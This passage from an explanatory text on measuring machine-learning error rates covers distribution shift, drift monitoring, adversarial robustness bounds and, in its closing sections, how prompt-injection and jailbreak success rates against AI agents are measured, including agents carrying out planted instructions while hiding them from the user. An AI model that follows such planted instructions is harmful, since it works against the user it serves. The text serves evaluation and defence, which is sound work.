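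A change in prevalence alone can't explain the lower AUC, because the AUC measures how often the model ranks an ill patient above a healthy one, which doesn't depend on how many there are of each. The patients, the way staff recorded their data, or the definition of sepsis must have differed. Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

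These results come from older, mostly narrow systems. Current language models are harder to test this way, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which inputs are new. Testers can use material written after training ended, or change the form of a task, as Rabanser and colleagues did when they reworded the instructions for agents. But their tests kept the tasks and the simulated customers the same, so moving to a new company with different customers could lower the success rate more than the rewording did.

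### Estimating the new error rate without new labels

New data are usually cheap and correct answers expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate an error rate from unlabelled data.

Reweighting works for covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input doesn't. It gives each old test case a weight equal to how much more common that kind of input has become:

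$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[w(x)\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

Suppose that 10 of the mail filter's 500 test messages were in Portuguese, and that its 10 errors were on three of those and seven of the 490 in English. After the company opens its office in Portugal, half of its mail is in Portuguese. Each Portuguese test message now gets a weight of 0.5/0.02 = 25, and each English one 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51. The estimated error rate is (3 × 25 + 7 × 0.51)/500, or 15.7%.

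That estimate depends heavily on ten messages. The Wilson interval for three errors out of ten is 11% to 60%, and that uncertainty alone means the overall rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 31%. If the test had contained no Portuguese mail, *P*(*x*) would be zero for half of the new messages and their weights would be undefined. The filter's error rate on the new mail could then be anything from 0.7%, if it got all the Portuguese messages right, to 50.7%, if it got them all wrong, and no weighting of the English messages could narrow that range.

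Real inputs have too many features for this kind of counting, so a common solution is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a 75% chance of being new, that input's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. If the classifier can separate old and new inputs perfectly, the old test is of almost no use for estimating the error rate on the new data.

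Estimating the error rate under label shift takes less information, and no new patients have to be diagnosed. The detector's alarm rate is *s*π + (1−*c*)(1−π), which has the same form as the equation for an imperfect language model judge, so the same correction gives the new prevalence π. At the general practice, the detector raises alarms for 5.85% of patients. The estimated prevalence is therefore (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.95 − 1) = 1%, and the error rate follows from the formula at the start of this section.

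Another method uses the system's confidence scores. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, find a threshold *t* on the old data such that the share of cases with confidence below *t* equals the known error rate. They then count the share of new cases below the same threshold:

$$\Pr_P[\text{confidence}<t]=R_P(f),\qquad \widehat{R}_Q(f)=\Pr_Q[\text{confidence}<t].$$

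The mail filter made 10 errors on the 500 test messages, so *t* is set at the score that 10 of those messages fall below. If 40 of 500 new messages score below *t*, the estimated error rate is 8%. The 10 low-scoring messages don't have to be the 10 errors, because the method uses only the count. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method fails when a system assigns high confidence to wrong answers on new kinds of data, for example if the filter lets through Portuguese spam with 99% confidence. Confidence scores often become less reliable when the data shift, which is when the method would be needed.

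### Accuracy on a line

Recht and colleagues also found a regularity that seems to offer a shortcut. When they plotted each classifier's new accuracy against its old accuracy, the points lay close to a straight line. For ImageNet, in percent, it was

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2.$$

A classifier that got 80% of the old ImageNet images right should therefore get about 68.6% of the new ones right. The slope for CIFAR-10 was 1.69. The ImageNet formula is an approximation, and it is less accurate at the extremes. The weakest classifier that Recht and colleagues highlight got 35.1% of the old images right. The formula predicts 18.8% for the new images, but the measured accuracy was 24.1%. For a classifier with 10% accuracy on the old images, the prediction would be negative. Later studies usually rescale both axes so that the points lie closer to a straight line.

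Fitting such a line normally requires labels for the new data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) replaced accuracy with agreement, the share of inputs to which two models give the same answer. Agreement can be measured without labels, and when accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks followed almost the same line. Suppose that pairs of models that agree on 90% of old images agree on 80% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 80% of old images agree on 69% of new ones. The line through these points has slope 1.1 and intercept −19, so a model that is 85% accurate on the old images should be about 74.5% accurate on the new ones.

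In *Accuracy on the Line*, John Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong linear relationships between models' accuracy on the original data and on new data across many data sets, but much weaker ones for some kinds of artificial image noise and for the tumour slides in WILDS. On those slides, models from the same training recipe differed in accuracy by several points at the new hospital, so a model's accuracy at the old hospitals poorly predicted its accuracy at the new one. D'Amour and colleagues described this problem as underspecification.

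Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, makes a similar argument about models that scientists use as measuring instruments. Two thermometers that rely on learned models may both pass the usual tests of average accuracy, calibration and robustness but still disagree by an amount that changes with the temperature. Žliobaitė proposes comparing several models that the same training procedure could have produced. A team can do this on new data without labels, and wide disagreement means that at least some of the models are wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the models may all share the same mistake.

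### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Unlabelled data show how often each kind of input occurs, but not what the right answers are. For example, the customer's opinion of the shoe shop's newsletter changes between spring and autumn, but the messages and the filter's confidence don't, so every method in the previous sections would report no change. The error rate on any set of unlabelled inputs could be as low as 0% or as high as 100%, because the system could be right or wrong about all of them.

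The disease detector is a less extreme example. Its alarm rate of 5.85% could mean that prevalence is 1% and sensitivity is unchanged, which gives an error rate of 5.05%. It could also mean that 10% of patients are still ill but a new laboratory machine has cut the sensitivity to 13.5%. The error rate would then be 13.15%, and the detector would miss 865 of every 1,000 patients with the disease. A manager who sees only the alarms can't tell these two situations apart.

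Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the shift, estimating a model's accuracy on new data is as hard as finding the best possible model for those data. An assumption such as "only the prevalence has changed" may be reasonable when people know why the data changed, as the general practice does, but it is much harder to defend when they have only noticed the shift in a log file.

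A team can avoid the assumption by labeling a small number of new cases. If it labels 100 randomly chosen cases and finds eight errors, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate runs from about 4% to 15%. The interval is wide, but it is valid for any kind of shift, as long as the labels are right and the data don't change again. For most teams, labeling seems a better use of a week than refining an estimate that needs no labels.

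### Watching a system after release

For the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with people who build, use and test AI systems. They sort monitoring into six kinds, covering whether the system works as intended, whether the service runs steadily, how people interact with it, security, compliance and large-scale effects. Error rates belong mainly to the first kind. Obstacles to this kind of monitoring include correct answers that are late, expensive or unavailable, missing baselines, and the difficulty of detecting drift, a gradual change in the data or in performance. Workshop participants also had not settled how often a team should check, or whether checks should follow a schedule or respond to particular events.

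The most direct way to monitor error rates is an audit, in which people regularly label a random sample of live cases. Suppose the mail filter's owner labels 500 messages a month and investigates if 17 or more are errors. At the old error rate of 2%, chance alone produces that many errors in about 2.5% of months. If the rate doubles to 4%, a single audit has nearly an 80% chance of catching the change. But if the rate stays at 2%, a year of audits has about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false alarm. Teams that check more often need a stricter limit or a method designed for repeated checks.

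Auditing only the alarms takes less work and shows how many are false, but it never finds a missed case. At the general practice, the detector raises no alarm for 9,415 of the 10,000 patients, and only 10 of those are ill. Examining 1,000 of these patients would be expected to find about one missed case. Measuring sensitivity after release therefore takes a lot of work for any rare condition, and a team that reports only the accuracy of its alarms leaves out how many cases the detector misses. Examining more of the patients who scored just below the threshold helps, provided the calculation corrects for having chosen them more often.

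Auditing language models poses further difficulties. People may have to read private conversations, which Rao and colleagues list as a barrier, and many answers are not clearly right or wrong. If a language model marks the answers, people also have to recheck its accuracy as the data change.

Often the correct answer becomes known without extra checking, but only after a delay. A lender learns which borrowers fail to repay only after months or years, so its measured error rate reflects old decisions. Counting errors too early also makes a system look better than it is. If 40% of missed frauds are discovered within a month, a true miss rate of 2% will look like 0.8% after a month. The lender can avoid this problem by comparing groups of the same age, such as January's cases after one month with February's after one month, provided that reports keep arriving at the same speed.

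Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome it predicted. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the record shows a false alarm. Effective treatment therefore makes the detector look less accurate. To separate detector errors from successful treatment, a hospital needs to compare similar patients with and without alarms, but withholding alarms may be unethical when the illness is serious.

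### What a drift alarm can detect

Because labels are slow to arrive, many monitoring systems also track the inputs. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) tested an alarm for input changes on intensive care data from two hospitals. For each of 34 features, such as body temperature, the software compares new patients with a reference group using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It applies a stricter significance threshold to each feature because it runs 34 tests at once. The reported drift scores match the share of features that differ significantly. For example, a score of 0.412 corresponds to 14 of the 34 features.

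For each of six batch sizes, the researchers drew 100 batches of patients from the same hospital as the reference group and 100 from the other hospital. The AUC in the table is the chance that a batch from the other hospital gets a higher drift score than one from the same hospital. The alarm goes off at a score of 0.30.

| Patients per batch | AUC | Batches from the other hospital that set off the alarm | Their average drift score |
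|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% | 0.039 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0% | 0.083 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.153 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% | 0.266 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.396 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.538 |

The difference between the hospitals is the same in every row, but the score rises with batch size because smaller differences become significant in larger batches. A fixed threshold of 0.30 therefore means something different for each batch size. With 100 patients, the scores separated the two hospitals almost perfectly, but the alarm never went off. A hospital that admits 20 intensive care patients a day would need 25 days to collect 500. Afdideh and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for small batches or adding up evidence across batches.

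None of the 100 batches from the same hospital set off the alarm. If the batches were independent, this would support a false alarm rate below about 3% by the rule of three, but they overlapped because the researchers drew them repeatedly from the same pool of patients. The researchers warn that observing no false alarms doesn't mean their probability is zero.

This kind of input alarm can't detect concept shift, so the shoe shop's newsletter would not set it off. It also checks each feature separately, so it can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose suspicious links in the old mail came mainly from unknown senders, and spammers then start taking over known senders' accounts. The total numbers of suspicious links and unknown senders may stay the same, even though more of the links now come from known senders. The alarm can also go off because of a harmless change. It is therefore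 better to treat an alarm as a reason to label more cases than as an estimate of the error rate.

### Choosing what to compare

AEGIS also decides whether a retrained model may replace the current one. It tests each candidate on a fixed "golden" set of cases and on the newest batch, and separately checks whether the model already in use is still safe. The researchers ran it on a simple sepsis classifier and deliberately introduced several problems. These runs show that the decision rules work as designed, but not how well they would detect unplanned failures.

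In the worst of the planned problems, the researchers added 25,000 corrupted records to the training data. The retrained model's sensitivity fell from 72% in the first version to 43%, and AEGIS rejected it. However, its AUC had fallen only from 0.922 to 0.912, and its specificity had risen from 93.3% to 99.9%. If 10% of patients had sepsis, the overall error rate would have fallen from 8.8% to 5.8%. A monitoring system that tracked only the AUC or the overall error rate could have approved a model that missed more than half of the sepsis cases.

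Chance variation can also trigger a review. AEGIS sent another candidate model for clinical review because its sensitivity was 2.1 points below the reference, more than the permitted 1.5. The golden set has 4,067 patients. If about a tenth of them had sepsis, the standard error of the sensitivity would be around 2 points, so a drop of that size could easily be chance. A paired comparison on the same patients would estimate the drop more precisely. The researchers call their thresholds illustrative and say that real ones need a formal risk assessment.

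Their other test used real differences between groups of brain tumour patients, some scanned before surgery and others after treatment. The model outlined the tumour core on each scan, and its score, from 0 to 1, measured how much its outline overlapped with an expert's. Between the seventh and eleventh updates, the score on the newest scans rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while the score on the golden set fell from 0.74 to 0.71. AEGIS rejected the eleventh model because of that fall. Whether that was the right decision depends on which patients the hospital will treat next. A fixed test set makes scores comparable over time, but if the hospital's patients change, it measures performance on patients the hospital no longer treats.

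## How is the worst-case error of a classifier bounded?

Labelling new cases measures an average error rate, not the worst-case rate under attack. As with the mail filter, testing a classifier with attacks gives only a lower bound on the worst-case rate, because the attacks may miss some errors. A mathematical proof that no permitted change can alter a correct prediction (a certificate) rules an error out, so the share of cases without one is an upper bound. On a given test set,

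$$\text{error rate under attack}\;\le\;\text{worst-case error rate}\;\le\;1-\text{certified accuracy}.$$

Certified accuracy is the share of cases that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate. *LiST* (2026) gives the same relation in terms of accuracy.

The two bounds are sometimes nearly equal. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a classifier of handwritten digits by changing each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white. Its accuracy fell to 93.96%, and its developers had already proved that it could not fall below 93.32%. The worst-case error rate was therefore between 6.04% and 6.68%, which left 64 of the 10,000 test images in doubt. Handwritten digits are unusually easy to classify, and the gap is normally much wider for photographs.

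### Defences that only looked strong

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong it is. One such attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the loss and pulls back any that have passed the permitted limit. If something in the classifier makes the gradient useless, PGD finds no images that fool the classifier, even though they exist.

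In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found this problem in seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Some defences cleaned up the image with a step that has no usable gradient. Others added randomness, or used such a long chain of calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers found ways around all of these. For example, they ran the clean-up step as normal but calculated the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. Against these attacks, six of the seven defences had an accuracy of 9% or less, not counting the extra training that some of them also used, and the seventh had 55%.

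The other two defences used adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. The better of them still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the new attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is too weak. One is that accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change an image without limit, and so could replace it entirely. Another is that an attacker with full access to the model does worse than one who sees only its outputs. A third is that random guessing finds errors that a gradient attack misses. Checking for these signs takes little effort, and a reported error rate under attack is hard to trust without it.

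### A standard attack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to work without adjustment for each new defence. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as an error if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, one searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and one queries the classifier up to 5,000 times without using gradients. They ran it on 49 published classifiers designed to resist attacks. For 48 of them, the error rate was higher than published, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

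Overconfidence explained some of these failures. If a classifier gives the right class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the usual gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the classifier's scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any decision. One of AutoAttack's two PGD versions therefore uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

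Another classifier in the study shows why one attack isn't enough. Its ordinary error rate was 20.7%, and its developers had reported 47.6% under attack. The smallest-change attack found no further errors, while the query attack alone raised the rate to 79.6% and all four attacks together raised it to 81.5%.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, because a stronger attack may find more errors. Developers can also tune a defence to resist one fixed attack. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues based on AutoAttack, therefore also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. It admits only classifiers that generally have usable gradients, involve no randomness and contain no optimisation loop. These restrictions exclude the most common ways of making an attack fail without making the classifier more robust.

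The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 when no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The figures for late 2020 come from an older copy of RobustBench, and the newest models in its current list date from 2024.

| Classifier | Error rate without attack | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.2% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 12.9% | 56.0% |
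| Best in late 2020 | 8.9% | 34.1% |
| Best in the current list | 6.3% | 26.3% |

The ordinary classifier is the most accurate of the four when there is no attack, but it misclassifies every image under attack. The best defended classifier makes only slightly more errors than the ordinary one on unattacked images, so making a classifier robust reduces its accuracy much less than it did in 2018. However, its 26.3% error under attack is still only a lower bound on its worst-case error, and failed attacks cannot establish an upper bound, however many are tried.

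### Certificates from random noise

Proving that a neural network's prediction can't change is difficult because the number of cases to check grows very quickly with the size of the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this by building a new classifier around the original one, *f*. The new, smoothed classifier runs *f* on many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and chooses the class that *f* gives most often. The noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, where pixel values are on a scale from 0 to 1.

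An attacker who changes the image slightly also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much, whatever *f* does. Let *p* be the probability that *f* gives a noisy copy the top class, and let *d* be the length of the attacker's change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. After the change, the top class still has a probability of at least

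$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The top class is certain to win as long as this is more than one half, which is true for every change shorter than the certified radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Suppose σ is 0.5 and *p* is at least 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. A change of length 1 would leave the top class with at least 63% of the vote. A change of that length could alter one pixel value by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

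Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to pick a candidate class, then label 100,000 new copies and count how many get that class. The new copies are necessary because the candidate may have led the first 100 partly by luck. They then use the exact binomial method to compute a lower limit for *p* from this count, with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is above one half, they put it into the formula for the radius; otherwise the procedure abstains. To get a lower limit of 0.99, about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies have to get the candidate class.

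The number of copies also caps the radius. If all 100,000 agree, the calculation is the same as for a test with no errors, except that 0.1% replaces 5%. The lower limit is then 0.99993 and the radius is 1.9, even if the true radius is infinite. With 1,000 copies, the largest possible radius would be about 1.2.

### A certificate can be valid for a wrong answer

Two error probabilities apply to a certified prediction. The first is the probability that the random noise happened to give too high an estimate of *p*, which makes the certificate false. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, this probability is at most 0.1% per image, and using more noisy copies can lower it further without reducing the radius much. The second is the classifier's ordinary error rate, which more copies do not reduce. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that a certificate proves that a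 prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier confidently labels a cat as a dog, the image gets a large radius within which the label is always "dog".

Certified accuracy counts a prediction only if it is both correct and certified as stable. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 had an ordinary error rate of 33% and a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, so its worst-case error rate for changes up to that length is at most 51%. That 51% includes the 18% of images that the classifier got right but could not certify at that radius, some of which may be safe. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 images, so these figures have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way.

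More noise allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image. Raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 and then 1.0 increased the ordinary error rate from 33% to 43% and then 56%. At σ = 1.0, certified accuracy was 12% at a radius of 3. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who releases *f* without the noise has no guarantee.

Developers should report how often a classifier gives an answer under attack, as well as its error rate. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, so for everyday predictions Cohen and colleagues use fewer noisy copies and abstain when the vote is too close. The classifier with σ = 0.25 abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise these rates with a change just inside the certified radius, which can make the vote almost even without changing the winner. The certificate remains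 true, but the user gets no answer. If a mail filter delivers every message on which it abstains, a spammer only needs to make it abstain.

Unlike attack tests, certificates do not require the correct label, so a deployed system can issue one with each prediction. Suppose the system certifies a radius of 1.16 around an image that an attacker may have changed by a distance of at most 1. The original image is within that radius, so the smoothed classifier would have given it the same label.

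### Certificates for larger models

Another kind of certificate needs only one run of the network and involves no chance. It relies on the network's Lipschitz constant, *L*, which limits how far the class scores can move for each unit of change in the image. The radius is

$$R=\frac{\text{top score}-\text{second score}}{L\sqrt{2}}.$$

With *L* = 1 and scores of 3.0 and 1.6, the radius is 1.4/1.414, or about 0.99. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper limit for *L*, but in an ordinary network this limit is far too high. If each of 30 layers could double a change, the product would be about a billion and the radius practically zero. Designers therefore build networks in which no layer can amplify a change, and train them to keep the top two scores far apart.

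Until recently this worked only for small networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of this kind with up to two billion parameters by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal, so that they can rotate their input but not stretch it. On ImageNet, for changes of length up to 1, the largest network's worst-case error rate is at most 77.6%, and its ordinary error rate is 59.0%. The corresponding figures for an earlier network were 85.8% and 81.2%. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier had already achieved lower rates, 63% and 43%, for changes of the same size in 2019. The newer method's advantage is that it gives a result that is certain after one run, whereas smoothing needs 100,000 runs and has a small chance of giving a false certificate.

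Enlarging a network did not always lower the bound on its worst-case error rate. When Hu and colleagues increased a CIFAR-10 network from 64 to 256 million parameters, its ordinary error rate fell from 18.5% to 15.0%, but the upper bound on its worst-case error rate rose from 54.1% to 56.7% for the largest image changes they tested on that data set. They attribute the rise to the data set's small size. After they added artificially generated training images, the bound fell to 45.1% for the larger network and 44.2% for a network twice that size.

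Most language models are transformers, which are harder to certify because their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another. These layers have no Lipschitz constant, meaning there is no fixed limit on how strongly a change in the input can affect the output. Replacements for attention exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of older image networks.

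Randomized smoothing makes no assumptions about the network, so it applies more widely. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extend it to models that answer in text about images. Two differently worded answers may mean the same thing, so a second classifier must sort the answers before the votes are counted, and the certificate is valid only if that classifier's error rate has a known limit. They also find that 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies are enough with little loss, which matters when each copy requires running a large model. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that certificates apply most naturally to single components, such as the part that processes the image. A certificate for that part does not cover how the model combines the image with text, writes its answer or follows instructions.

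### What neither bound covers

Both bounds apply only to the permitted set of changes. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary classifier had an error rate of 25.6%, while the three trained to resist small pixel changes had error rates between 61% and 78%. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage, but fog is an exception, and tests with small pixel changes would not have revealed it. Two limits on pixel changes may not be comparable either. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels produces a change of length 1.7, so a certificate with a radius of 1 does not cover the attacks in the RobustBench table.

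Both bounds are also averages over images, and some images are much easier to attack than others. For Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.5, 37% of ImageNet images had a correct label and a certified radius of at least 1, 20% had a correct label but a smaller radius or none, and 43% were errors before any attack. Some classes can also be easier to attack than others. If a classifier with ten equally common classes has a worst-case error rate of 20% on nine of them and 80% on the tenth, its average is 26%. An attacker who can choose the starting image will choose one from the tenth class, so developers should also report the bounds for each class.

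A common objection to this line of research is that small pixel changes are unrealistic. Someone who wants to fool a camera can put a sticker on a road sign, and has no reason to keep every pixel within 8 levels of its original value. Brau and colleagues also note that harmful changes this small rarely occur by chance.

Researchers usually defend the limit on pixel changes because it gives the test a definite answer. Anyone can check whether an altered image is within 8 levels of the original without arguing about whether it still shows a cat. That precision allowed Croce and Hein to prove that 48 published error rates were too low, and a certificate would be impossible without it. Attacks on language models have no comparable limit that everyone accepts. This is a convincing reason to use small pixel changes for comparing defences, but the resulting rate doesn't predict how often a camera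 will misread a sign with a sticker on it.

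## How is the error rate of language models under attack measured?

Researchers test image classifiers by limiting how much an attacker can change the pixels, then searching for the worst change within that limit. Text has no equivalent limit, because one added word can reverse the meaning of a request, a complete rewrite may preserve it, and someone who controls a web page can put any text on it. Testers of language models instead have to decide how many attempts the attacker gets, whether the target is a bare model or a finished product, and what counts as a success, and each decision changes the measured rate.

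A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make the model break its developer's rules. A prompt injection is usually an attack on the user by someone else, who plants an instruction in an email, web page or file that an agent reads while working for the user. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction. Testers call this "indirect" prompt injection when distinguishing it from "direct" injection, in which the user tries to override the agent's instructions.

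### What counts as a success

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label changes. When the target is an agent, testers need a way to decide whether it did what the attacker wanted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's report on its tests of the model, describes a browser test in which another Claude model made that decision. Anthropic considers the results conservative, because the judge missed almost no successful attacks but sometimes counted failed ones as successes.

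Such false alarms add up over many attempts. Suppose an agent resists every attack, but the judge wrongly reports a success 1% of the time. With one attempt per scenario, the measured attack success rate is 1%. With 100 attempts, the judge will report at least one success in about 63% of scenarios (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In newer browser tests, Anthropic uses a program that checks inside the test environment whether the attack worked.

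The measured error rate also depends on what counts as a successful attack. One large public competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. By that rule, 8,648 of 272,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. The rate would have been the same or higher if every harmful action had counted.

Testers also have to choose which attacks to include in the denominator. An agent that gets lost before it reaches the planted instruction can't follow it, so counting that attempt would make the agent look safer than it is. In its browser tests of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic therefore counted only attacks that the agent had seen. Anthropic reports that 8.0% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, so a rate of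 1.4% could mean one or two successes in every environment or many successes in a few.

### One attempt and a hundred

The attack success rate at *k*, or ASR@*k*, is the share of test scenarios in which an attacker succeeds at least once within *k* attempts. It is the attacker's version of pass@k. If each attempt on scenario *i* has an independent chance *p*ᵢ of success, the rate over *N* scenarios is

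$$\text{ASR@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^k\Big].$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at 10 and 63.0% at 100. If every attempt on every scenario had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or 38%, at 10 attempts and 99% at 100. The measured rates are lower because scenarios differ in difficulty. Attackers succeed in the easy scenarios within a few attempts, so further attempts there don't raise the rate. They may never succeed in the hardest ones.

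The table compares the reported rates with three invented sets of scenarios, all with the same one-attempt rate.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported for Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | not reported |
| 4.7% chance in every scenario | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| 7.5% chance in 63% of scenarios, none in the rest | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% |
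| 9.1% chance in half the scenarios, 0.3% in the other half | 4.7% | 32% | 63% | 98% |

The last two rows are both within 2 percentage points of every reported rate, but at 1,000 attempts one gives 63% and the other 98%. So even a test with 100 attempts doesn't show how often an attacker who makes more attempts could succeed, and a one-attempt rate is much less informative.

The formula also assumes that attackers learn nothing from their failures. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested three leading models as attackers against three as defenders in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw each reply and could change its approach over 15 rounds, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. Success rates were 0–1% in the first round and 8.3–19.0% over all 15. If the rounds had been independent, the first-round rates would have led to only 0–14% over all 15. Extrapolating from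 one attempt can therefore underestimate the success rate as well as overestimate it.

The Decoder describes the Opus 4.5 figures as rates for "very strong" prompt injections, but they probably also cover jailbreaks. They come from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which the security firm Gray Swan built from attacks that had worked on several models. The system card has one chart for indirect prompt injections alone and another that adds direct injections and jailbreaks. The 63.0% probably comes from the combined chart, because Anthropic later published rates of only 5% to 21% for indirect attacks on three newer Claude models at 100 attempts. A company that trusts everyone who uses its agent is mainly concerned with indirect attacks, so the combined rate would probably overstate its risk.

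### One model in several products

Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives separate rates for different uses of the model. The rates in the table are for extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. The safeguards include probes, which are small detectors that check the model's internal activity for signs of a planted instruction.

| Use | Scenarios × attempts | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, without → with safeguards |
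|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 × 200 | 7.0% → 2.1% | 57.5% → 37.5% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 14 × 200 | 7.1% → 5.1% | 50.0% → 57.1% |
| Web browsing | 129 × 10 | 31.5% → 0.5% | 62.8% → 3.9% |

Without safeguards, attempts succeeded more than four times as often in the browser as in coding, but with safeguards they succeeded less often in the browser than in coding. The table doesn't prove that browsing is inherently riskier than coding, because an automated tool called Shade attacked the coding agent, while professional testers wrote the browser attacks.

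In the screen test, safeguards appear to have raised the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack from 50.0% to 57.1%. The difference is one scenario out of 14, in which one of 200 attempts succeeded with safeguards and none without. Turning off extended thinking raised the success rate in coding without safeguards from 7.0% to 17.4% of attempts, but lowered the browser rate from 31.5% to 17.8%.

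VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% browser rate applies to Anthropic's own browser products with their full safeguards. Companies that build their own agents on the model through Anthropic's API don't get those safeguards automatically, so the 31.5% rate is closer to their situation until they add safeguards of their own.

Safeguards can also block legitimate work. An agent that refuses every task has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. With safeguards on, coding attacks succeeded in 2.1% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.4% against Opus 4.7. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.8 still balances resisting attacks and avoiding false alarms better. Outsiders can assess that argument only if Anthropic publishes the false alarm rate alongside the attack success rate.

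Comparing cards for different models is even riskier. Shade succeeded in 0.3% of coding attempts against Opus 4.5 and in 7.0% against Opus 4.8, both without safeguards. Gray Swan had trained a stronger version of Shade before the later test because Shade had stopped finding successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is easier to attack.

### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

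Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, reports that no attack succeeded in any of the browser test's 129 scenarios when the agent ran in auto mode. This mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 scenarios gives a 95% upper limit of about 2.3% on the share of scenarios in which an attacker would succeed within ten attempts. Using all 1,290 attempts would lower the limit to 0.23%, but attempts on the same scenario aren't independent. In the screen test of Opus 5 without safeguards, for example, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario.

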